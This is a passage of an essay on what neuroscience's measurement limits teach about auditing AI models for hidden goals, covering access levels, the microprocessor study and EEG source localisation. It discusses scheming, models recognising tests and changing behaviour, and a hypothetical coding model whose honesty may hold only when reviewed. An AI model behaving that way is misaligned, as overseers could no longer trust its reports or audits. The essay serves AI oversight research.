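# What neuroscience's limits with coarse measurement teach about black-box auditing of AI

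## What an outside auditor can observe, and how it compares with measuring a brain

Black-box auditing of AI means judging a model only by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical black-box investigator as a regulator or incident team that arrives after something has gone wrong and needs the model holder's cooperation to get deeper access. Many audits look for ordinary faults such as bias, false medical claims or weak safeguards. A harder kind tests whether the model pursues an aim that its developer did not intend or did not disclose.

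*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) includes harm from a system "pursuing the wrong goal" among the risks that auditors should cover. The most worrying form is scheming, which Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for this behaviour, defines in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) as models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. The developer may be as unaware of an unintended goal as the auditor, and the two can then look for it together. But if the developer knows about the goal and hasn't disclosed it, the auditor still depends on the developer for evidence.

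Neuroscientists face part of the same problem as outside auditors of AI. They can rarely observe individual cells in a living human brain, so they have inferred what the brain computes from scalp voltages, blood oxygen and the abilities people lose after a brain injury. Only some of those inferences held up. How much AI auditors can learn from this record depends on how similar their measurements are to those used in neuroscience.

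### What there is to measure in a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words drawn from a fixed list. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the list, converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the sequence and starts again. The usual conversion is

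p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of token i and p_i is its probability. Everything a user sees comes out of that loop, whether it is a recipe or a thousand lines of code. A model that acts as an agent works the same way, except that some of its tokens are commands for other software to carry out.

Between the input and the logits lie many layers of simple units. Each artificial neuron, as He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe it, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the result:

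a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_nx_n)

The w's are weights. Training sets them, and they normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. The number a is an activation, which the model computes again for each input. Very roughly, weights correspond to the strengths of the connections in a brain, and activations to the firing of its cells.

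Most outsiders reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to the developer's servers and get text back. The weights stay on those servers. Developers often place filters before and after the model, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that black-box access does not let an auditor study these filters separately. A refusal from a filter can look identical to one from the model.

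### What an auditor may receive

In rough order of depth, a developer can offer an outsider the following.

1. Text outputs. The auditor writes prompts and reads the answers. Better versions of this access, in the scheme of Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add the model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought"), snapshots from earlier in training, and a "helpful-only" variant that has had no training to refuse.

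2. Output probabilities. Suppose that a model, at the point where it must answer yes or no to a forbidden request, answers yes once in 10,000 runs. An auditor who can only sample needs about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a single yes, since 0.9999 to the power 30,000 is about 0.05. With access to the probabilities, one query is enough to read off the 0.0001. The shortcut works when the choice turns on one token. For a long plan the auditor is mostly back to sampling.

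3. Activation summaries made by the developer. The developer records activations, reduces them and hands over the result. That might be an average, a score from a detector for dishonesty, a description in words, or a list of the most active features (a feature being a pattern of activations that researchers have matched with a concept). Brundage and colleagues suggest AI-powered summaries as one way to share material too sensitive to hand over directly.

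4. Permission to fine-tune. The auditor trains the model further on chosen examples and watches what comes out, which can bring dormant behaviour to the surface. The training can run on the developer's servers, so the auditor may still never see a number from inside. The result is also a changed model, a close relative of the one the public uses.

5. Full weights. The auditor can read every activation on any input, switch off components, and compute gradients, which give the effect on an output of a small change to any number inside. Casper and colleagues describe a near-equivalent, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

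Besides these five, an auditor can be given what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. This information is more like a patient's medical history than a scan.

People in the field usually classify an auditor's access as black-box (inputs and outputs only), white-box (full internals) or grey-box (anything in between), but they define grey-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues count chain of thought as black-box access, while the glossary of Brundage and colleagues counts it as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box access or its near-equivalent. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, the grey-box investigator is a company that deploys somebody else's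 model, so it has the logs, standing instructions and records of tool use but cannot see the internals. The term "grey-box audit" therefore means little unless the auditor lists what the developer provided.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that, as of September 2026, outside evaluators had mostly tested models through external interfaces before release.

### Three ways of measuring a brain

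Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp. *Review on solving the forward problem in EEG source analysis* explains that large, distant electrodes detect only the summed activity of many neurons active in step. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygen, which *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* describes as an indirect measure of neural activity that lags it by a few seconds. Lesion studies record which abilities people lose after damage to a particular part of the brain. *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* (Moore, Demeyere and colleagues, 2023) explains that they can therefore identify regions a function needs, not just regions involved in it.

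fMRI measures the brain in small blocks called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* puts the sides of a voxel in the range of millimetres.

| Brain measurement | What the scientist gets | Nearest AI access | Where the pairing is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing, no instrument | Answers, choices, response times | Text outputs, with output probabilities as a graded reading of each choice | The auditor can put thousands of questions to fresh copies of the same model |
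| EEG | A voltage per electrode, summed over many neurons, with timing in milliseconds | An average or a single detector score for each token | Physics settles what an electrode adds up; the developer settles what a summary adds up |
| fMRI | Blood oxygen in millimetre blocks, seconds late | A summary by layer, or a list of the most active features | Features arrive with names that somebody attached to them; voxels do not |
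| Lesion studies | Abilities lost after damage | Removing components, which needs white-box access; fine-tuning is a distant relative | The auditor can undo the damage and try again |
| No equivalent in people | Every connection and every cell's activity | Full weights | – |

An auditor with only API access has less to go on than an EEG laboratory, whose signal is crude but does come from the brain itself. The auditor is more like a psychologist who sets tasks and watches how people perform them. Comparisons with brain imaging apply only when the developer shares some information about the model's activations.

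### Two senses of "goal"

All of these measurements might be evidence about a model's goals, but "goal" has two meanings. It can mean a pattern in behaviour, where the model's actions tend to bring about a certain outcome across the situations people have observed. It can also mean whatever inside the model causes it to steer toward that outcome across varied situations, including untested ones. That cause could be a compact representation of the outcome or a loose collection of habits that happen to promote it.

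A coding model might write honest test reports whenever a reviewer will read them. It may be optimizing for accuracy or for the reviewer's approval. Both aims produce the same reports as long as reviewers read everything and catch every falsehood, but they can produce different reports when there is no reviewer.

Whether an audit needs to establish the cause of a model's behaviour or only the pattern depends on what the auditor wants to claim. The pattern is enough to report that a model sabotaged a task, or to refute a developer's claim that it never does, and a single transcript may be enough to show it. The pattern is also enough to estimate how often the sabotage happens, provided the tests resemble the use in question. A claim that the model will behave well under untested instructions, when no one is reviewing its work, concerns the cause. An auditor who has seen only behaviour can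 make that claim only by assuming something about what produced the behaviour. The same is true of a claim that retraining has removed an aim and not just its visible signs.

Part of the auditor's original question is whether the developer intended an aim. No measurement of the model can answer this, because it is a fact about the developer, so the auditor needs documents and people willing to talk. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box access is the minimum any auditor should have, but they acknowledge that black-box audits cannot reveal developers' intentions.

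### Marr's three levels

The standard way to separate such questions in neuroscience comes from David Marr, who studied vision. He proposed that a full account of an information-processing system must cover what the system computes, what procedure it uses, and what hardware it runs on. He and colleagues illustrate these levels with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, it adds. At the algorithmic level, it might use decimal numerals, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when a sum reaches ten, or it might use binary. At the implementation level, it could be a set of gears or a silicon chip. For a language model, the implementation level usually means the network's weights, units and layers, not the chips in the data centre.

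A goal belongs at the top level if it means a pattern in behaviour, and mainly at the middle level if it means an internal cause. The middle level covers how the model represents an outcome and uses that representation to choose its next step, and particular weights and activations implement this at the bottom level. Deception, which He and colleagues use as their running example, divides in the same way. At the top level, researchers ask what counts as lying and under which conditions the model does it. At the middle level, they ask how the model represents the truth and the intention to depart from it, and whether different lies come from one procedure or several. At the bottom level, they ask which components carry those representations, and whether those components sit in one place or are spread through the network.

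An answer at one level narrows the possibilities at the others but seldom settles them. Many different mechanisms can carry out the same function, and He and colleagues cite work showing this even for small neural circuits. A complete list of parts doesn't reveal the function either. Biologists have mapped all the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and their connections, but the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves. An auditor with only text outputs starts at the top level, function, and has to guess at the mechanisms below. Full weights give an auditor the complete bottom level, but the auditor still has to work out the levels above it.

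The top level can also be ambiguous. Many image-recognition networks that were trained to recognise objects turned out to rely heavily on surface texture, where people rely more on shape. One researcher may say that such a network's goal is to recognise objects and that texture is its method, while another may say that its goal is to recognise textures. He et al. consider both descriptions defensible and conclude that a model may not do what its developers think they are training it to do, which applies directly to audits. The two descriptions predict much the same answers on ordinary photographs. To distinguish between them, someone has to think of showing the network an unusual picture, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin.

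### Where the comparison is uneven

A model is much easier to study than a brain. Anyone who has the weights can copy the model and test each copy without affecting the others. If they fix the random choices and use the same software and hardware, the same input produces the same activations, whereas a neuron's firing can vary between identical experiments. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that AI researchers have access to a model's full activity without noise, and can paste activity from one token into another or delete and swap whole layers.

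AI researchers can also train a model to have a known flaw (the result is called a model organism), keep a copy from before the training, and check whether a detection method finds the difference. Neuroscientists can't do anything similar with people. In the classic lesion case, a patient known as H.M. could no longer form new memories after surgeons removed tissue from his medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus. His case is strong evidence that the hippocampus matters for memory. But *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* stresses that lesion studies are only quasi-experimental, because the scientist cannot rule out differences that existed before the damage. AI researchers can check for such differences because they still have the original model.

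Nearly all of these advantages go to whoever holds the weights, usually the developer. An auditor using an API can repeat a prompt, but often cannot hold the random choices constant or be sure that the model is the same one as last week. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) observes that even experimenters who know every low-level detail of an artificial network can struggle to find a satisfying explanation of how it works, and with perfect data they cannot blame outside factors. Brains may be easier to understand in one respect. He and colleagues suggest that if biological learning acts more locally than the training of artificial networks, it may produce more modular structure, which would make it simpler to say which part does what.

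An auditor is worse placed than someone measuring a brain in two further ways. First, a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research raised this concern about the low rates of deception it found in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Second, the developer may choose what the auditor sees. Brundage and colleagues write that when auditors get non-public information at all, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

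Outside auditors are starting to get deeper access, but developers still shape its terms. OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. One of them is Apollo Research, whose team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months under what Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), judged the pilot much more restrictive.

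*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the publication terms, which show such control in detail. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. That helps readers judge how much is missing but doesn't supply the missing evidence, which is where signs of an aim would be if a developer wanted to hide it. Brundage and colleagues reserve their highest level of assurance for audits that could rule out serious deception by the company itself, and they consider such audits not yet feasible.

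## The microprocessor test of neuroscience methods

Neuroscientists have wondered whether their methods would explain a brain if they could record everything in it, as an auditor with a model's full weights can do with the model. In 2017, inspired by a semi-serious essay about a radio, the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried those methods on a computer chip that engineers already understood completely.

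### Lazebnik's radio

Yuri Lazebnik, a biologist who studied how cells kill themselves, was puzzled that his field seemed to understand less as it published more. A mathematics teacher had once advised him to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, so in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002) he imagined biologists trying to repair a transistor radio. The radio had about a hundred components, roughly as many as a reasonably complex signalling pathway in a cell.

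His biologists buy a large supply of identical radios, open them and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles and note which damage stops the music. Somebody finds a wire that the radio cannot play without. The wire leads to a long extendable metal object, which they name the Most Important Component. A graduate student elsewhere finds a graphite object, shows that the radio can play without the metal one, and names the new object the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two the radio needs. (Readers who know radios will recognise two aerials for different wavebands.)

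The experiments in the story are sound, but they don't explain how a radio turns radio waves into sound. The biologists can fix the radio if one part is visibly burnt. They probably can't if several adjustable parts are slightly out of tune, because the fault wouldn't show in how the parts look or connect. Lazebnik blamed the lack of a formal, quantitative language like the engineer's circuit diagram. He answered the objection that cells are too complex for engineering methods by arguing that an approach that works poorly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complex one.

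### The chip and its three behaviours

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) turned the thought experiment into a real one, using the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor that ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's game console. A group called Visual6502 had already removed the casing from several chips, photographed the silicon through a microscope, traced the wiring of the processor's 3,510 transistors and built a simulation accurate enough to run commercial games. The simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire without noise, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

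Jonas and Kording treated the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviours of an animal and simulated ten seconds of each. The simulator was too slow and had no working controls, so nobody played, and the recordings show the games starting up.

Jonas and Kording could grade the results because the processor's design was known. A processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next one. Carrying it out often means moving numbers between small stores called registers, or sending them to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Computer science students learn this account as undergraduates, and Jonas and Kording asked how close each method would bring a newcomer to it.

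### What each analysis found

The first analysis used the chip's wiring diagram. An algorithm that groups neurons by their connections sorted the transistors around three registers into several "types". One type held stored values in time with the clock, two mostly inverted signals, and another controlled traffic between the registers and a shared data line. These groups reflect real differences in function, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the grouping mixed local circuitry with chip-wide layout. It did not reveal the cycle by which the chip fetches and decodes instructions.

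In the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor in turn to stay switched on and checked whether the game still drew its first frame. Lesions to 1,565 transistors had no effect, lesions to 1,560 stopped every game, lesions to 200 stopped two games, and lesions to 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many, which doesn't affect the argument.) The 186 belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, so it would be a mistake to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors", as a neuroscientist might. A game fails if its start-up code needs the damaged circuit, and Jonas and Kording expected the pattern to be of little use for predicting which lesions would stop other games.

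Next they looked for tuning, the tendency of a cell to fire more for some stimuli than others. They counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and compared each transistor's recent spikes with the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A small number were strongly tuned to brightness, and the paper displays five. None of the five has a direct role in setting the brightness. The Economist's report on the study, *Through a glass, darkly* (2017), points out that a separate chip drew the picture. Jonas and Kording suspected that the tuning reflected different stages of the game.

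In a sample of 64 transistors, pairs were almost uncorrelated, but the transistors did not act independently. Scrambling their labels drastically changed how often many of them switched together, which would not happen if they were independent. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and coordinated group activity in living neurons. They often take it as a clue to how the cells interact, but on the chip it came from very simple interactions.

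Jonas and Kording next ran the analysis closest to an averaged activation summary. They added up the switching within a patch of the chip and smoothed it over time, as an electrode in brain tissue or an fMRI scanner does with neural activity. As in brain recordings, the power of these averages fell with frequency roughly as a power law, and different regions had different rhythms. Brain researchers have read such power laws as a sign that the brain organises itself near a critical point, and such rhythms as a clue to how regions communicate. On the chip, the particular rhythms were by-products of the computation and revealed little about the flow of information.

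The team then used these regional averages to estimate which regions influence which, with a method called Granger causality. It compares two predictions of a signal Y, one from Y's own past and one that also uses the past of another signal X:

Y_t = Σ_k a_k Y_(t−k) + e_t

Y_t = Σ_k c_k Y_(t−k) + Σ_k b_k X_(t−k) + u_t

If the errors u are reliably smaller than the errors e, X "Granger-causes" Y. The version used here also accounts for the other recorded regions. It correctly found that the instruction decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that collects arithmetic results. In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. In Donkey Kong, it reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and nothing in the output distinguishes this false link from the correct ones.

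Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, later measured this kind of error at the level of single transistors. They disturbed transistors one at a time and recorded which others changed immediately afterwards. In one stretch of Donkey Kong, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs showed a causal effect. They then tested how well standard methods could find such pairs from undisturbed recordings. Granger causality and plain correlation each had an average precision of 0.13, so roughly one flagged pair in eight was real. Guessing would score about 0.01, so both methods did better than chance. Both also scored above 0.8 on a more familiar measure, the area under the ROC curve, but that score looks respectable mainly because true pairs are so rare.

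The last analysis used all the transistors at once. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates a large table X, here of transistor activity over time, as a product WH of two much smaller tables with no negative entries, by minimising ||X − WH||². Jonas and Kording kept six components, chosen by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. One component tracked the chip's clock, another the opposite phase of the clock, and a third the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches are correct, and they are the study's most successful result. But the labels came from the list of known signals, so someone who knew nothing about processors would have had six unlabelled curves.

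### The argument and how much it needs

Jonas and Kording concluded from four premises that analysing more data in the usual ways may not lead to an understanding of the brain.

1. Engineers know how the chip works, so an account of it can be right or wrong.
2. Standard methods, given complete recordings of the chip, did not produce the right account.
3. The chip is easier to study than a brain. It has far fewer parts, all of one type, it behaves deterministically, and experimenters can do anything they like to it.
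4. A method that fails on an easier system is unlikely to succeed on a harder one.

Premise 4 repeats Lazebnik's reply and is the weakest of the four. It fails if a method relies on some property that brains have and chips lack.

The results also support a narrower conclusion that doesn't depend on premise 4. The chip produced tuned units, weak pairwise correlations and regional rhythms much like those of a brain, and the usual interpretations were wrong. So these patterns can appear without the mechanisms that researchers tend to infer from them. However different brains and chips are, a neuroscientist who takes a rhythm as evidence that two regions are communicating needs some further reason to think so.

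### Objections and replies

In a public question session, *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), Jonas said that many colleagues accepted the criticism of other methods but found it unfair to the one they used themselves.

The most common complaint was that a chip is not a brain. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary from one occasion to the next, have spare circuits that take over when others fail, and rewire themselves as they learn. Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning specialist, told The Economist that the 6502 does one thing after another while a brain does many at once, and that neuroscientists have made real progress on vision. Jonas accepted both points. The paper urges caution about generalising from processors to brains, but says there is little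 reason to expect the methods to be more meaningful on a brain.

A neuroscientist's essay, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, gives a more specific reason why they might be. Engineers deliberately keep the levels of a computer separate, so that any program can run on the chip and transistor designers can ignore the games. Learning doesn't keep levels separate, because it improves a brain's performance by adjusting the same connections that carry out its computations. This may tie individual cells more closely to things in the world. Researchers have found neurons that respond to a particular celebrity, and interpretable units in language models, which training also shapes gradually. The argument seems right as far as it goes, so the chip study is poor evidence that looking inside language models will fail. The essay also concedes that nobody has a complete mechanistic account of either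 brains or language models.

The study also covered only the start-up of three games, so although it recorded every transistor, it captured very little of the chip's behavior. Jonas and Kording acknowledged this and said that lesions would have meant more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They added that neuroscientists face the same problem because almost any task engages many processes at once. In his slides for a talk on the work, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, Kording suggests a remedy for most of the methods. Lesion studies would need targeted instructions, tuning curves would need many programs, and dimensionality reduction would need far more varied states. The slide says "No idea!" for rhythms and Granger causality.

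Critics also objected that real scientists test theories, whereas this study applied methods without a theory to test. Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure is not comparable to a whole field spending decades on specialised tools and theories. Jonas and Kording largely agreed about theory, and wrote that they could have searched for adders if they had known to look for them. But they worried that the number of possible theories of the brain is enormous, and that guessing one and testing it will work only if the brain is fairly simple.

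*Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* reports a case where a theory did help. The study took up Jonas and Kording's challenge with the circuit that tracks a fruit fly's heading, which has fewer than a hundred neurons. Its author worked out the effective wiring, then searched for connection strengths that would make the circuit behave as a ring attractor, a loop of cells in which the position of the active patch represents a direction. With this hypothesis, the author knew what to look for. Similarly, an auditor who suspects a particular aim has a much easier task than one who must find whatever aims a model has.

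Finally, the study left out newer methods. Jonas and Kording described their tools as "classic" techniques that graduate students learn, and acknowledged that newer ones might do better. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster proposes driving small groups of transistors directly and observing the results to work out first the logic gates, then the adders, then larger modules. This could plausibly work on a chip, but Benster notes that nobody knows whether a brain divides into such modules.

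Wang and Kording's study gives this objection some experimental support. They trained a neural network on recordings from half the chip's transistors during Donkey Kong, using the measured effects of disturbing transistors as the correct answers. On the other half, its average precision was 0.48, against 0.13 for the standard methods, and it did about as well on the two games it had not trained on. So the recordings contained causal information that the standard methods missed. But the network needed known answers to learn from, and a network trained on simulated fMRI data did worse on simulations unlike those in its training. Knowing which transistors affect which also falls far short of explaining how the chip adds.

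### Full access and tested methods

In the study, complete recordings of the chip did not produce an understanding of it, so white-box access does not guarantee that an auditor will discover a model's goals.

Access is still valuable. Jonas and Kording needed the wiring diagram to run any of these experiments, and they called it the crucial first step toward the simulation. But an explanation requires more than a perfect copy. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), written partly in response to the chip study, proposes that a proper account must be economical as well as faithful, which rules out storing a simulation of the whole system. Coward (2024), in *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena*, adds that engineers understand computers with trillions of transistors because they have descriptions at several levels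 and can translate between them. The methods in the chip study did not provide such a hierarchy.

The other lesson is to try a method on a system whose workings are known before relying on it elsewhere. This holds even if every objection to the chip is correct, because a critic who thinks the chip is a bad stand-in for the brain can choose a better one. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) recommends the practice for research on tinnitus. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Grace Lindsay prefers artificial networks to chips as the test system because the networks share more basic properties with brains.

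AI researchers now build test systems for this purpose. A compiler called Tracr turns a short program into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so researchers know what each part of the network does. These networks have unnatural weights, so a project called InterpBench retrains them to resemble ordinary models while keeping the same circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) draws on this work for a set of 84 circuits with 163 labelled components, which it uses to grade explanations written by AI agents. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes circuits known by construction as the clearest source of correct answers for methods that try to locate circuits.

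Lindsay warns, though, that an analyst who already knows the answer may be steered toward it and give the method the credit. Hand-built examples also favour methods that find simple mechanisms, while a trained network may contain something nobody has thought of. Lindsay would rather use a method's explanation to predict the result of a new experiment, then test that prediction. Blind audits provide another safeguard by hiding the answer from the investigators. Finding a small circuit with a known function also doesn't show that a method can find a goal.

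### Where the game was

All three games ran on the same transistors with the same wiring. Donkey Kong differed from the other two because of its program, a sequence of instructions held in memory outside the processor, so even a complete inventory of the chip's parts would not have included the program.

Jonas and Kording could see periodic patterns in the chip's activity that were specific to each game, so a statistician could probably have learned to tell from the transistors which game was running. But to find out what a player is supposed to do in the game, an investigator would have to work through the instructions or watch somebody play.

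Language models have no exact counterpart to this split between chip and program. The processors in a data centre will run any model. The weights are closer to the program, since training puts into them most of what distinguishes one model from another of the same design. An auditor who studies weights and activations is therefore better placed than someone probing a 6502. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), however, argues that common interpretability methods repeat the chip study's mistake, because researchers apply them without a prior theory of which structures do what. The lesion result is a reason to take that warning seriously. If disabling a component stops a model from deceiving people, the component may represent an intention to deceive, or it may do something as general as keeping track of what another person knows.

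Some of what directs a model is in the text it receives rather than in its weights. This text includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any notes that an agent has saved for itself. Two copies with identical weights can pursue different goals because their instructions differ, much as one chip ran three games. An auditor who gets a summary of activations without the text behind them may therefore miss the model's goal. An auditor may also miss it if the recordings come only from situations where the goal doesn't affect what the model does. Jonas and Kording's recordings had this second limitation. The goal in Donkey Kong is to climb past the barrels to the top, but the recordings covered ten seconds of start-up with nobody at the controls, when nothing on the chip depended on that goal.

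## Signals that mix many sources: EEG, fMRI and activation summaries

Jonas and Kording could read every transistor on their chip separately, but an EEG electrode, an fMRI voxel or a developer's summary of a model's activations combines many sources into one number. Predicting that number from known causes is the forward problem, and it has one answer, while the inverse problem of working back from the number to its causes can have infinitely many.

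### Why a scalp voltage has no unique source

In 1853 the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz showed that different arrangements of current inside a conducting body can produce exactly the same voltages on its surface. EEG researchers now write the problem as

y = Ls + noise

Here y is the list of voltages, one per electrode, and s is the list of strengths of all possible sources in the brain. A negative strength means the current flows the other way. The matrix L describes how strongly each source affects each electrode. Researchers calculate L from a model of the head, which they usually build from a brain scan and assumed values for how well brain, skull and scalp conduct electricity.

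In EEG, the possible sources far outnumber the electrodes. In *Simultaneous human intracerebral stimulation and HD-EEG, ground-truth for source localization methods*, Mikulan, Russo and colleagues (2020) allowed for 4,098 possible sources in each half of the brain and recorded from 256 electrodes. That makes 8,196 unknowns and at most 256 equations. Even without noise, the source strengths could vary along at least 7,940 independent directions without changing any reading.

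A case with two electrodes and three sources shows what this means:

L = [[1, 1, 0], [0, 1, 1]]

The first electrode adds up sources 1 and 2, and the second adds up sources 2 and 3. If both electrodes read 1, the two outer sources may be active and the middle one silent, s = (1, 0, 1), or only the middle one may be active, s = (0, 1, 0). Any s = (t, 1 − t, t) gives the same readings, because adding a multiple of (1, −1, 1) to s changes neither one.

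If the sources were in the state (1, −1, 1) and nothing else were active, both electrodes would read zero. The cortex of a real brain is folded, and currents on facing sides of a fold can similarly cancel before they reach the scalp.

Better recordings don't help with this. Averaging a thousand repetitions removes most of the noise and leaves t as unknown as before. To get a single answer, the researcher has to add an assumption. The minimum-norm method assumes that the brain uses as little current as possible, and so it picks the solution with the smallest sum of squares:

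t² + (1 − t)² + t²

This is smallest at t = 1/3, which gives s = (1/3, 2/3, 1/3). If the truth was (1, 0, 1) or (0, 1, 0), the method has returned neither, although its answer reproduces both readings perfectly. (For any L with independent rows, the noise-free formula is ŝ = Lᵀ(LLᵀ)⁻¹y. Practical versions add a term that stops the estimate from chasing noise, and the researcher has to choose its size.)

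A researcher who assumes instead that as few sources as possible are active gets (0, 1, 0). One who sees on the scan that the middle location contains fluid and no neurons gets (1, 0, 1). All three answers fit the data equally well, and the third is the best supported only because of the scan.

The readings do determine the answers to some questions. Sources 1 and 3 are equally strong in every solution (t, 1 − t, t), so the researcher knows this without assuming anything. To test other questions, the researcher can write each one as a set of weights on the sources, multiply each weight by the matching entry in the invisible pattern (1, −1, 1), and add the results. The readings determine the answer exactly when the sum is zero. "How much stronger is source 1 than source 3?" has the weights (1, 0, −1), which give 1 − 1 = 0. "How strong is source 2?" has the weights (0, 1, 0), which give −1,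 so more recording from these two electrodes can't answer it.

### Tests with current at known points in the brain

EEG localization can still be useful if the added assumptions are good. To test them, researchers need a signal whose origin they know. Surgeons sometimes implant thin electrodes in the brains of people with drug-resistant epilepsy to find where the seizures start. If a doctor passes a small current between two neighbouring contacts on an implanted electrode, the scalp electrodes pick up a signal from a known place.

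Mikulan and colleagues did this in 61 sessions with seven patients. For each session, they computed 4,800 solutions by combining three widely used inverse methods with many settings and several numbers of scalp electrodes. The best solution in each session put the peak of the activity 5.39 mm from the true site on average, and 12.16 mm away in the worst session. The researchers could pick the best solution only because they knew the true site. Across all the settings, the error generally ranged from about 2 mm to about 50 mm, and they note that nobody had a principled way to choose the settings. A doctor who didn't know the true site would have the same 4,800 candidates without knowing which was the most accurate.

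The errors also reflect the assumptions. The minimum-norm method's error grew by about 0.7 mm for every extra millimetre of source depth. That makes sense, because the method looks for the solution with the least current, and a source near the scalp needs less current than a deep one to produce the same voltage. The peaks of the best solutions were accurate, but the estimated current spread over roughly 40 mm around the true site, while the real source was a pair of contacts a few millimetres apart. The same smearing turned (0, 1, 0) into (1/3, 2/3, 1/3).

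Unnwongse, Rampp and colleagues (2023), in *Validating EEG source imaging using intracranial electrical stimulation*, ran a similar test with 37 scalp electrodes and analysed data from nine of the 11 patients enrolled. They assumed, correctly in this case, that each signal came from a single compact source, and they tried 11 values for the conductivity of the skull. This gave them 3,619 estimated locations that fitted the scalp data acceptably, with a goodness of fit of at least 80 per cent. Mean errors ranged from 10.3 to 26 mm, depending on the depth of the source and the assumed conductivity. With the standard adult value, the mean error was 14.4 mm for sources within 10 mm of the inner skull and 23.4 mm for those more than 40 mm deep. The choice of conductivity made a considerable difference for deeper sources, but no significant difference for those less than 20 mm deep.

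How much an error of 2 to 3 cm matters depends on the decision. Unnwongse and colleagues point out that it might not affect a plan to remove a whole lobe, but it matters for a small operation or for placing an electrode.

These are good results for a problem with no unique solution, but they hold for a single strong, compact source, active at a known moment and repeated dozens of times, in a head that the researchers had scanned. Natural seizures are harder to locate. Unnwongse and colleagues cite one comparison in which the estimated source was on average 47 mm from the seizure's starting point as located with implanted electrodes, and another in which the median distance was 30 to 33 mm. Errors in the reference may explain some of that gap, because implanted electrodes sample only part of the brain and doctors have to judge by eye where a seizure began.

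Scalp electrodes also miss some sources entirely. *Simultaneous invasive and non-invasive recordings in humans* (Pigorini, Avanzini and colleagues, 2024) reviews early work that recorded epileptic discharges from the scalp and the surface of the brain at the same time. Scalp electrodes caught 90 per cent of the discharges that covered more than 10 square centimetres of cortex, 10 per cent of those that covered less than 10, and none of those that covered less than 6. A patient can therefore have frequent discharges that don't appear in a scalp recording.

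### From neurons to the fMRI signal

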